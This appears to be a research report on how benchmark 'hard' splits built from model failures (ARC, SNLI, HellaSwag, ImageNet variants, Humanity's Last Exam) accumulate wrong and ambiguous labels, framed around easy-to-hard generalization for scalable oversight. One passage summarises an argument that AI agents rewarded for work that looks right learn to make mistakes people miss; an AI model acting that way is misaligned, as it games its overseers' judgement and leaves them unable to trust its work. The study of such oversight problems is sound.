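# Benchmark questions called hard because earlier models failed them: what the selection picks up and what it does to easy-to-hard experiments

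## What it means to define a hard question by a model's failure

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, is a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions, mostly from American school tests for pupils in grades 3 to 9. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released it in 2018 to test question-answering programs. It has two parts, an Easy Set of 5,197 questions and a Challenge Set of 2,590. (ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, is unrelated despite the name.)

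The Easy Set includes the question "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", with the choices speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. The Challenge Set includes "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", with the choices luster, mass, weight and hardness. The mineral question may well be easier for anyone who knows the word "luster".

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, sorted the questions by running two simple programs on them, with no input from pupils or teachers. One program searches web text for a matching sentence, and the other scores how often words turn up together. Both got the mineral question wrong, so it went into the Challenge Set. Both got the barometer question right, though one correct answer would have been enough to keep it out.

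Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the rule "only approximates the informal goal" of finding hard questions. Their figures show that the approximation is loose. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set, and third-grade questions make up 3.6% and 3.4%. If the programs had picked out what pupils find hard, one might expect the Challenge Set to have a larger share of questions for older pupils. The figures show that the sets aren't divided by school level, but they don't prove that pupils would find the two sets equally hard, since every grade's tests mix easy and difficult questions.

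In this report, an item is one question with its answer options. Its official label is the answer the dataset's makers record as correct, and the wrong options are distractors. A filter model is a program whose failures decide which items stay (ARC has two). A survivor is an item the filter models failed, and the survivors make up the hard split.

"Failed" means only that the model's answer differed from the official label. The filter records the same failure whether the question needs reasoning that the model lacks, the label is wrong (a label error), or the question is ambiguous, meaning that careful people disagree about it or that more than one answer is defensible.

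### Giveaways in the wording

Many of the relevant datasets use a task called natural language inference (NLI). A program reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. This premise entails that at least three people are on the dock, is neutral towards the hypothesis that she is selling the sticks to support her family, and contradicts the hypothesis that she takes no money for them.

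Crowd workers wrote each of these hypotheses to fit a given label, and their habits left patterns in the wording. For example, they often added "not" to make a contradiction, or a motive to make a neutral sentence. These patterns, called annotation artifacts, give away the answer without the intended reasoning. Gururangan and colleagues trained and tested a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of the test items right in SNLI, a large NLI dataset with image captions as premises, where always choosing the most common label would get 34%.

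Gururangan and colleagues then split the items much as Clark and colleagues did in the same month, calling those that their classifier failed "Hard" and the rest "Easy". The best of three stronger NLI systems scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. "Hard" here means that one classifier couldn't get the answer from the hypothesis alone, which is quite different from what a teacher would mean by the word. The Hard part may also still contain artifacts. They point out that if one deletes every contradiction containing "no", then "no" becomes a clue that the answer is one of the other two labels.

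### Four ways to use a failure

ARC uses failures to sort questions that already existed. The programs leave the wording, the options and the official labels alone.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The researchers kept each passage and its true ending, had a language model write false endings, and selected as distractors the ones that a filter model had trouble telling from the true ending. This technique, called adversarial filtering, comes from an earlier dataset, *SWAG* (2018), which also selected its distractors for difficulty.

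In adversarial collection, people write new items to make a live model fail. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid workers to write hypotheses that the model would misclassify, and had other people check the ones it did misclassify.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) used AFLite to remove the items in finished datasets whose labels a simple classifier could predict most reliably. They said they wanted to remove artifacts, and they did not claim to measure difficulty. But accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% after filtering, so someone might understandably call the remaining items the hard part of the dataset.

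The differences affect how easily mislabeled questions get in. If an ARC question has a wrong answer key and both programs choose the option that is actually correct, the question goes straight into the Challenge Set. In Adversarial NLI, a worker's mislabeled example has to pass review by other people first.

### Why alignment researchers want easy and hard questions

The makers of these datasets mostly wanted a test that current programs could not pass. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, use a hard split for a different purpose.

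Training a model usually requires somebody to say which answers are right. People can do that dependably for easy problems but often can't for hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite error rates as high as 40% among PhD holders and PhD students on sufficiently specialised physics problems. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving a model good feedback when it is difficult to tell whether its output is correct. One hopeful answer is to avoid labelling hard problems by training the model on easy ones, where the labels are good, and seeing whether the ability carries over. How well a model trained this way does on hard problems is called its easy-to-hard generalization.

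The basic experiment compares three versions of the same model on hard test items. One is trained on easy items, one is trained on hard items, and one is left untrained. Hase and colleagues summarize the comparison in a ratio called the supervision gap recovered. If easy training does nearly as well as hard training, labelling hard problems may matter less than it seems to.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute recently stated the motive in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider the plan to hand alignment research to AI agents, and argue that much of this research consists of tasks without clear criteria of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people reward the agents for work that looks right, the agents will learn to make the mistakes that people miss. The two remaining options are to improve the supervision,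 for instance by breaking a task into parts that people can check, or to train on related tasks that are easier to supervise and rely on generalization. As an example of the second option, they suggest training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be able to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest.

Nobody can measure whether this worked, because scoring the model on the task that matters requires someone who can grade that task, and the exercise assumes that nobody can. So researchers use hard problems with known answers as stand-ins. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can check and a layperson cannot, and research questions whose answers became known after the model's training data ends. A public benchmark with an easy part and a hard part is a stand-in that is much easier to obtain.

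Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only on items that people had already labelled reliably, and that their results may not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions. The requirements for a hard split in this kind of experiment therefore conflict, because its items should resemble problems that people cannot label, but their own labels must be correct. A program's failure on an item doesn't guarantee that the item meets either requirement.

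### Three meanings of "hard"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using "hard" for three different properties. A question can be hard for people to answer, hard for people to label reliably, or hard for a given model.

A question can be hard for people in that fewer of them get it right, it takes them longer, or it requires training that most people lack. Hase and colleagues used six measures that they regard as human ones: school grade, expert rating, cognitive skill required, question length, answer length, and number of reasoning steps. The correlations among their measures were fairly low, so even difficulty for people is not a single quantity. They also pooled ARC's Easy and Challenge sets and re-sorted the questions, so "hard ARC questions" in their experiments does not mean the Challenge Set.

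A question can be **hard for people to label reliably**, in which case its answer key may not be trustworthy. This is different from being hard to answer, and either can occur without the other. Proving a theorem may take years, but Bowkis and colleagues class it among the tasks where success is verifiable and experts agree on what is correct. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) discusses an item whose premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece and whose hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Judging it takes no expertise and about ten seconds, but the four annotators disagreed. Two called it neutral, since the premise gives no upper limit, one called it a contradiction, and one called it an entailment.

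Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to determine which of these disagreements are mistakes. They had the four annotators explain each label in a sentence and then, at least a month later, judge all the explanations anonymously, including their own. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still stands by their explanation. On the preprints item, the annotator who had said contradiction took it back, but two of the others found the explanation acceptable, so the distinction between a label error and an ambiguous item is slightly unclear. Of 500 items, 188 had at least one label error by this test. The items came from a pool on which earlier annotators had already disagreed, so this is not an error rate for NLI in general or for official labels.

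Ambiguity and labelling error seem to occur together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, found that ambiguous NLI items were roughly nine times more likely to be mislabelled.

The study inferred ambiguity from the pattern of the annotations, so the link between ambiguity and errors is partly a result of the method. When the study counted as errors only the labels that annotators themselves later rejected, the odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous items.

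**Hardness for a given model** is the only one of the three that a filter model's failure measures directly, and it can have very little to do with the other two. In 2019, people got 95.6% of HellaSwag right, while the best model Zellers and colleagues tried got 47.3%.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of 1,170 ARC questions from the answers of 5,611 language models, using a statistical method from educational testing that works out each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. Difficulty for models correlated only weakly with grade, expert rating and the other human measures. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it the way it is already going (it speeds up) ranked in the hardest tenth. Two large models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, got it wrong.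 The way the test presents or scores the options seems a much likelier cause than the physics. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do by holding back sediment ranked in the easiest tenth. Both questions come from the Challenge Set, so both of the 2018 programs got the dam question wrong, although it is among the easiest ARC questions for later models.

Difficulty for models is still weakly related to difficulty for people, though. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, grouped its items by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles for which all three judgments were correct and 17.8% of those for which all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three were wrong. Three judgments per puzzle are few for measuring human difficulty,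 but the gap between people and the strongest model is large.

Questions with flawed reference answers also appear hard for models. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 5,000 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, to look for descriptions that separate hard questions from easy ones. Of its top five descriptions, having a flawed reference answer had the largest effect. Such questions scored about 3.7 points higher on the difficulty scale than the rest, whereas questions that require several dependent steps of calculation scored about 1.5 points higher. Only about 1% of the questions had flawed answers, so the estimate is based on few examples, but even the low end of its confidence interval is 3.0.

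The result may depend on which meaning of "hard" an experimenter chooses. Hase and colleagues, relying mainly on human measures, concluded that easy training data works surprisingly well for hard tests. Kordi and colleagues, relying on model failures alone, found that the benefit was limited and shrank as the gap in difficulty between training and test data grew. They give the choice of measure as one reason for the disagreement. It can't be the whole reason, because Hase and colleagues' conclusion also held when they tried one model-based measure.

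## Why wrong labels collect among the items a model fails

Wrong answer keys make up a larger share of a hard split as the filter model improves. A better model gets more of the correctly labelled questions right, which removes them from the split, and it fails the mislabelled ones more reliably.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that a share π of the items in a pool of N are mislabelled, that a share c of these mislabelled items survive the filter, and that a share f of the whole pool survives. There are πcN mislabelled survivors and fN survivors in total, so the error rate among the survivors, θ, is

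θ = πcN / fN = πc / f

Because c is at most 1, θ is at most π/f. People who build a hard split can usually estimate this bound, since they know f exactly and can make a rough guess at π. If 3% of the pool is mislabelled and 10% survives, at most 30% of the survivors are mislabelled. If only 3% survives, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 items are mislabelled and the filter model fails 95% of those 300. The hard split then contains 285 mislabelled items. The rest of the split consists of correctly labelled items that the model fails, and a better model fails fewer of them.

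| Correctly labelled items the model fails | Correctly labelled survivors | Mislabelled survivors | Survival share f | Error rate θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3,233 | 285 | 35.2% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 970 | 285 | 12.6% | 22.7% |
| 1% | 97 | 285 | 3.8% | 74.6% |

A stronger filter model therefore produces a hard split with a higher share of wrong labels. The number of wrong labels is 285 in every row, but the split contains fewer correctly labeled items.

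One can also write this in terms of odds. Let h be the share of correctly labelled items that the model fails, i.e. the first column of the table. Then f = πc + (1 − π)h, and

θ / (1 − θ) = [π / (1 − π)] × (c / h)

The filter multiplies the odds of a wrong label by c/h, where c is the model's failure rate on wrongly labelled questions and h is its failure rate on correctly labelled ones. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions fails three quarters of them whether the label is right or wrong, so c/h is 1 and the hard split has the same share of wrong labels as the pool. If a model instead gets 90% of the correctly labelled questions right and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other options, it will agree with a wrong official answer only about 3% of the time. Then c is about 97%, h is 10%, and the odds of a wrong label go up nearly tenfold.

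The weak point here is the assumption that c is close to 1. The person who wrote the wrong answer may have made a natural mistake, and a model may well make the same one. The question then goes into the easy part of the dataset with its wrong label. One has to measure how often this happens.

### What 66 image classifiers all get wrong

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this for images rather than text. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 kinds of object, and two teams have relabelled its 50,000 validation images. For ReImageNet, people drew a box around every noticeable object from scratch, while for ReaL they accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed. Guo relied mainly on ReImageNet and counted an original label as wrong if the picture contained no such object, which was true of 11.1% of the labels.

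Guo ran 103 publicly available classifiers on these images, then selected the images that one classifier, several, or all of a group failed. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, failed about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those are mislabelled. All 66 classifiers in the main group failed the same 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 whose labels can be clearly judged right or wrong using ReImageNet, 61% are mislabelled.

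Much of the remainder isn't what a benchmark builder would want either. A further 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier could reasonably have named a different one. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which none of the 66 classifiers named anything that was really there. This is the kind of image that a hard benchmark is supposed to collect. (Guo made this count after the planned analyses.)

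Putting these figures into the formula gives c, the share of mislabelled images that survive, as about 58% for ResNet-50 and about 21% for all 66 classifiers. The corresponding share of correctly labelled images, h, is 19% and 1.6%. Both values of c are far below 95%, and requiring enough classifiers to fail does remove most of the wrong labels. But it removes correctly labelled images much faster, so the ratio c/h rises from about 3 to over 12.

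One likely reason for the low c is that the 66 classifiers learned from ImageNet's own training labels and picked up some of the same mistakes. A language model could similarly learn a popular misconception that appears in both its training text and the answer key.

Guo fitted a curve to 462 of these filters and found that each time the survival share f halves, the error rate among the survivors rises by a factor of about 1.4. The factor is 1.34 if f falls because more classifiers have to fail, and 1.49 if it falls because one classifier gets more attempts, each on a different crop of the image. If c stayed constant, the error rate would double with each halving, so the smaller increase is another sign that wrongly labelled items drop out too.

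The figures for individual classifiers fit the claim about stronger filter models. Of the images that AlexNet, an early and weak classifier, gets wrong, 18% are mislabelled. The share is 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers, and the correlation between accuracy and the mislabelled share is 0.95. Guo points out that this largely repeats the earlier finding, because a more accurate classifier by definition gets fewer images wrong. It still suggests that a hard set built with a current model starts out with about the same share of wrong labels as the strictest sets built with older models.

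For filters made from two other groups of classifiers, 36 in all, the curve's predictions of the label error rate were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Guo also reran the selection rule of ImageNet-D, a published hard benchmark that required four models to fail each image. The curve predicted 41.5% wrong labels, and the true figure was 41.4%. These tests all used the same ImageNet images, and the curve was less accurate on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection made by the same procedure. It predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers fail would be mislabelled, but the true figure was 67%.

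It also predicted too few errors for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, where 0.8% of the test labels are wrong. The strictest filters leave between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those are mislabelled. A typical CIFAR-10 classifier fails 47% of the mislabelled images, close to the 53% for an ImageNet classifier, but it makes far fewer mistakes on the correctly labelled ones. The best CIFAR-10 classifier fails only 0.8% of all the images. Its failure rate f then equals the label error rate π, so θ equals c. If the filter model is good enough, a hard split can therefore contain many wrong labels even when the full dataset has few.

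The curve erred in the opposite direction, predicting too many wrong labels, when the filter models could choose from only some of the classes. ImageNet-A, another published hard benchmark, uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Rerunning its selection rule on ImageNet with only those 200 classes leaves 2.3% of the images, and 24% of these are mislabelled, compared with a predicted 60%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the same rule leaves 6.9% of the images, of which 28% are mislabelled. Restricting the options made the filter look three times as strict without making it better at picking out wrong labels. Multiple-choice questions restrict the options even more, so a low survival share on such a test may not indicate as many wrong labels as it would on ImageNet. The comparison isn't exact, since a multiple-choice question with a wrong key usually still has the right answer among its options.

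The main weakness of the study is its ground truth, which makes the exact percentages less reliable than the direction of the result. The two relabelings agree on whether the label is right for 86% of images, but most of these are images whose labels are obviously right. Of the 5,410 images mislabelled according to ReImageNet, only 3,008 are also mislabelled according to ReaL. ReaL finds more errors overall (15.7% of all images and 69% of those that all 66 classifiers fail). Wrong labels are more common among the failed images by either standard, though the relative increase is somewhat smaller with ReaL.

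Guo also tested a dataset closer to language, VQA v2, which consists of questions about photographs, each answered by ten people. The official answer is the most common of the ten. Guo called it disputed if fewer than half of the people had given it. The official answer is disputed for 19% of all questions, typically 44% of the questions that a single model fails, and 66% of those that six models all fail. One question in this last group is "What is this man doing?" The official answer, "dissecting worm", came from two of the ten people. Others said "science", "examining" and "fixing something".

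These official answers aren't exactly wrong, but a model is unlikely to produce "dissecting worm", so the question stays among the failed items. Ambiguous questions collect there in the same way as mislabeled ones. Ambiguity also depends heavily on the type of question. Among the questions that all six models fail, only 1% of the yes/no questions have a disputed answer, compared with 79% of those that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no. Guo notes that earlier work on adversarial filtering likewise found that annotators agree less often about the examples the filter keeps.

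### Where wrong labels did not collect

The same paper contains some evidence against a simple story in which every hard benchmark is full of errors.

The released version of ImageNet-A doesn't seem to have an unusually high rate of wrong labels. A volunteer judged 200 of its images for Guo without seeing any model's answers, and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to decide (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), compared with 11.1% for ImageNet. This is probably because ImageNet-A's makers had people go through the filtered images and choose clear pictures of a single object. When Guo applies the filter alone to the same classes in ImageNet, the rate of wrong labels rises from 6.5% to 24%.

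However, this is one person's judgement on a small sample. If all 60 unclear images are mislabelled, the rate is 37%. ImageNet-A's pictures also came from elsewhere on the web, and the error rate of the pool they were selected from is unknown, so the comparison with ImageNet can't quite show that selection didn't raise the share of wrong labels.

AdVQA is a set of questions about photographs that people wrote to fool a model. Guo expected it to have a larger share of disputed answers than VQA v2 but found a smaller one, 10.5% against 19.2%. At least two other people had checked each AdVQA question, and it was kept only if two of them judged that the picture was enough to answer it. Guo suggests that this check removed the ambiguous questions, but proposed this after seeing the result. The two datasets also differ in their pictures and question writers. Even so, ImageNet-A and AdVQA both suggest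 that wrong and ambiguous labels accumulate when nobody checks the items that models failed.

Removing some of the bad labels may not be enough. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model, CLIP, misclassifies in all 324 crops tried. Its makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels before releasing it. About half of the released images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those that Guo could check, none of the accepted answers is correct.

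One might expect that correcting so many labels would change the scores a lot, but it barely does. Guo rescored the models so that only objects really present in the picture counted. The best model went from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. The reason is that two effects cancel. The best model gained credit for 26% of its previous errors, and lost credit for 13% of its previous successes, where it had agreed with a label for something that wasn't in the picture. (If one adds the correct answers but keeps the wrong ones as well, its score rises by eight points.)

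This is good news for people who only want to rank models, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know what the score measures, because a fair number of the answers marked correct reproduced ImageNet's labeling mistakes.

Some of these images are hard even when correctly labelled, but they are a small minority of what the filter selects. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers fail and kept the 444 that both relabelings confirm as showing only the labelled object. Thirty-six other classifiers got 44% of these right on average, against 79% for ImageNet as a whole.

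### Evidence from questions and answers

Guo cites a companion study, in preparation, that applies the same analysis to the answer keys of text benchmarks. It does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so no one appears to have measured the whole relation for text using a fully relabelled pool and a range of filters. The evidence for text is more scattered.

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, collected 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks that combine text with images, and gave each question to 12 models, eight times per model. No model was ever marked right on 695 of the questions. Human reviewers confirmed that 27.8% of these, or about 193, were defective. Some had a wrong official answer, some were ambiguous, and in others the scoring program could not recognize a right answer, for example because the model had rounded differently or used a synonym. A filter that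 selects questions models fail will pick up this last group just as it picks up wrong labels, because in both cases right answers are marked wrong.

The 27.8% may be too low. In the review procedure Yuan and colleagues describe, human experts looked only at questions that at least three of five AI judges had flagged, so any defect the judges missed would be left out of the figure.

The review confirmed 1,569 defective questions in total, or 6.7% of the original pool. On these numbers, defects are about four times as common among the questions that every model fails. The real ratio is probably smaller, because the team had already removed questions that were too easy or that models could answer without the image, and did not check those for defects. Only about one in eight of the confirmed defects are among the 695 universally failed questions. On the rest, at least one of the 96 attempts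 matched the official answer. As on ImageNet, a strict filter discards most of the wrong labels, but the items it keeps still have a high rate of them.

Smaller studies of text questions show how the defects arise. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a question about logical fallacies in which options C and D are two names for the same fallacy. All 120 model responses chose one or the other, but the key accepts only one. In a maths problem from the same study, the original solution gives 6 but the benchmark's official answer is 12, so a model that solves the problem correctly will always be marked wrong. The error came from the software that prepared the dataset, which looked for the last number in a box and found one that was part of a formula.

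*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and checked the original exam papers for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had got right. It found two wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. The other questions were either difficult in themselves or depended on a picture or an earlier question that the models did not have. Neither a wrong key nor missing material makes a question difficult in any useful sense.

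By contrast, *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean-language evaluation, attributes only 342 of 5,808 wrong responses (about 6%) to defective questions, and another 45 to a missing passage, table or figure. This suggests that defective questions explain few ordinary failures, but the study counts single responses. Selecting questions that one model got wrong once is a very weak filter, and the formula predicts that it would raise the share of wrong labels only slightly.

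### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known text example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. To collect questions that the leading models of the time could not answer, Phan, Gatti and colleagues required contributors to try each one on several models before submitting it. All of the models had to fail if the question called for a short written answer, but one could be right if it was multiple-choice, to allow for a lucky guess.

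Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions defeated the models and went on to human reviewers. If one treats this as a survival share of 19%, the bound gives an idea of the danger. Should just 5% of the attempted questions have had a wrong answer, then up to 27% of those that reached the reviewers could have had one. (This is rough, because contributors could rework a question and try again.)

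The reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Contributors could win $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question was accepted could be a co-author of the paper. A subtly wrong answer made it easy to submit a question that the models failed, and the contributor might not notice that the error was the reason.

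FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, it checked 321 text-only questions with one of these agents and some independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether they supported the other 20% depended on interpretation. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes the audit's discussion of a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an element of which people have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that it may not be "noble", and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It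 blamed the requirement that questions defeat the models, which it thought had encouraged "gotcha" questions.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with the official answer in about 18% of cases. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question on which at least one expert disagreed, a method they say is close to FutureHouse's. They argue that one reviewer is often too few, since in several cases the answer depended on a decades-old paper that only one of the reviewers knew about. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, after removing or revising kinds of question found to be a problem in an earlier check.

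This is a fair point about method, but it also illustrates the earlier distinction between questions that are hard to answer and questions that are hard to label. If confirming an answer takes several experts and a rebuttal from the author, the label isn't very dependable, even when it turns out to be correct.

A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* by Zhai, Wang and colleagues, followed in February 2026. The team, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside experts, using models as a cross-check. They passed 668 questions without changes and revised 1,143. For the other 689, they could not settle whether the question and answer were sound. Some revisions affected only the written explanation, which isn't scored, so one can't conclude that 1,143 answers were wrong.

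Some of the errors are basic. One question described a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements and asked where the damage was. The official answer was the reticular formation, but the correct answer is the midbrain, where that nerve originates. Another question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece of it. It asked what fraction of the pieces the second model accepts if the two models are identical. In theory the fraction is 1, but the official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences.

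With the corrections, the models' scores on the text-only questions rose by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the wording or the answer, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 14% to 52% on these. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed questions gives an estimate of the share of text-only questions that were changed, which is about 26% for most of the models. That is similar to the other audits' estimates, which is somewhat reassuring because the audits used very different methods.

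None of the audits shows how much of the error rate is due to the filter. That would require knowing the error rate among the questions the models answered correctly, and those questions were left out of the exam. Experts who write difficult questions quickly for prize money might get a fifth of the answers wrong even without the filter.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the unchanged questions right, compared with 52% of the corrected ones. We would expect this gap if many of the corrected questions were fairly easy and got into the exam because their listed answers were wrong. But this evidence is suggestive at best. Zhai and colleagues based their corrections partly on model answers, which would favour the models, and the unchanged questions include the ones they could not settle.

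## How ARC sorts science questions with two simple programs

The two programs that sorted ARC are far weaker than the models used to screen questions for Humanity's Last Exam. They are also simple enough that one can often work out why a question ended up in the Challenge Set.

### How the solvers choose an answer

Both solvers use the same collection of web text, which is about 50 billion words long. The first, which Clark and colleagues call the IR solver (for information retrieval), looks for a sentence that states the answer. It works as follows:

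1. It joins the question and one answer option into a single query and sends this to a search engine.
2. It takes the top-scoring sentence that shares at least one meaningful word with the question and at least one with the option. The score is roughly a measure of how many words the sentence and the query have in common, with rare words counting for more.
3. It does the same for the other options and chooses the one whose sentence scored highest.

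For "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", the query with "pressure" returns sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer." The best matches for speed, humidity and temperature score lower, so the solver answers correctly. For "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", Clark and colleagues found nothing on the web resembling "you can determine luster by looking". The correct answer, luster, therefore has no advantage, and the solver chooses a wrong option.

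The second solver ignores sentences and looks at which words tend to appear near each other. It uses a quantity called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For two words or short phrases x and y,

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y both appear in the same ten-word stretch of text, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if they were independent. Suppose (with invented numbers) that "barometer" appears in one stretch in 100,000 and "pressure" in one in 1,000. If the two words were independent, they would appear together in one stretch in 100 million. If they actually appear together in one in 500,000, that is 200 times as often, and the PMI is log 200, or about 5.3.

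The solver splits the question and each option into single words, sequences of two or three words, and pairs of words with a gap between them. It calculates the PMI between every piece of the question and every piece of the option, then chooses the option with the highest average. It gets the barometer question right because "pressure" appears unusually often with both "barometer" and "air", but it gets the mineral question wrong because "mineral" appears unusually often with "hardness" and "mass".

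Hardness is a property of minerals, but the phrase "just by looking at it" rules it out. The words in that phrase are very common, so they probably count for little in either solver.

A question goes into the Challenge Set only if both solvers fail it, and a tie counts as a failure even if the correct option is one of those tied. This may matter for questions whose options reuse the same words. One Challenge question asks what happens to a rocket's mass and weight once it escapes Earth's gravity. The correct option is that the mass will stay the same but the weight will change, and one distractor is that the mass will change but the weight will stay the same. These options contain the same words in a different order, so a search engine that only compares words can't tell them apart.

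Both solvers also score each option separately, which is a handicap on questions that ask for a comparison. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) argues that separate scoring is the main reason the Challenge Set looks harder for modern language models too.

### What the baseline scores show about the Easy Set

Clark and colleagues ran several other programs on the test portion of each set (1,172 Challenge questions and 2,376 Easy ones).

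| Program | Challenge | Easy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search solver, as used for sorting | 1.0% | 74.5% | 73.5 |
| Co-occurrence solver, as used for sorting | 2.0% | 77.8% | 75.8 |
| Search solver with a different text collection | 20.3% | 62.6% | 42.3 |
| TupleInference | 23.8% | 60.8% | 37.0 |
| DecompAttn | 24.3% | 58.3% | 33.9 |
| DGEM | 27.1% | 59.0% | 31.9 |
| BiDAF | 26.5% | 50.1% | 23.6 |
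| TableILP | 27.0% | 36.2% | 9.2 |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |

The first two rows show that the Easy Set is quite mixed. At least one solver got each Easy question right, so the two Easy scores have to overlap by 74.5 + 77.8 − 100 = 52.3 points. In other words, both solvers answered only about half of the Easy questions correctly. The search solver alone got another 22%, and the co-occurrence solver alone got the remaining 26%. (These figures are very slightly off because the solvers receive partial credit for ties.)

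Some of these successes must be luck. A program that guesses at random among four options is wrong three quarters of the time, so two programs that guess independently are both wrong 9/16 of the time, or 56%. At least one would be right on the other 44% of questions, which would go into the Easy Set by chance.

If the solvers had been guessing in this way on all 2,590 Challenge questions, those questions would be the 9/16 that both solvers got wrong from a larger group of about 4,600. The remaining 2,000 or so would be in the Easy Set and make up 39% of it. The next table compares this with what actually happened, applying the percentages from the test portion to the whole dataset.

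| Result | Expected from guessing on 4,604 questions | All of ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Both solvers wrong | 2,590 | 2,590 |
| Only the search solver right | 863 | about 1,150 |
| Only the co-occurrence solver right | 863 | about 1,330 |
| Both right | 288 | about 2,720 |

The actual numbers are large enough to allow for that much luck. But 2,000 is an upper estimate, because the calculation assumes that the solvers choose evenly among the options and independently of each other. Both use the same web text, so they will often make the same mistake. If they always chose the same option when guessing, they would both be wrong 75% of the time, and only about 860 questions would be in the Easy Set by luck. The number falls further if the text steers the solvers towards distractors, as it did with "mineral" and "hardness". My best guess is several hundred questions, though the published scores aren't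 enough to confirm this.

### What happens with a different text collection

Along with the questions, Clark and colleagues released the ARC Corpus, 14 million science-related sentences from the web. When they ran the search solver on this corpus instead of the original text, its Challenge score rose from 1.0% to 20.3% and its Easy score fell from 74.5% to 62.6%. Its combined score on the two sets hardly changed (about 50% before and 49% after), but it answered different questions correctly, and the gap between its Easy and Challenge scores shrank by about 30 points.

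If Clark and colleagues had used the ARC Corpus for the sorting, roughly a fifth of the current Challenge questions would be in the Easy Set, and many current Easy questions would presumably be in the Challenge Set.

A score of 20.3% is also below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, by more than the margin of error of 2.5 points. Clark and colleagues suggest that the two text collections share some misleading material. The original search chose a wrong option on practically every Challenge question, because questions it answered correctly were left out. If the new collection also mentions minerals mostly in connection with hardness, the new search will wrongly choose "hardness" again. Even a small effect could explain the score, since a solver that repeated its old choice on 19% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 20.3%.

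So the Challenge Set contains both questions on which word matching is useless and questions with distractors that score unusually high on word matching. A program that works in a similar way will have the same problem with those distractors.

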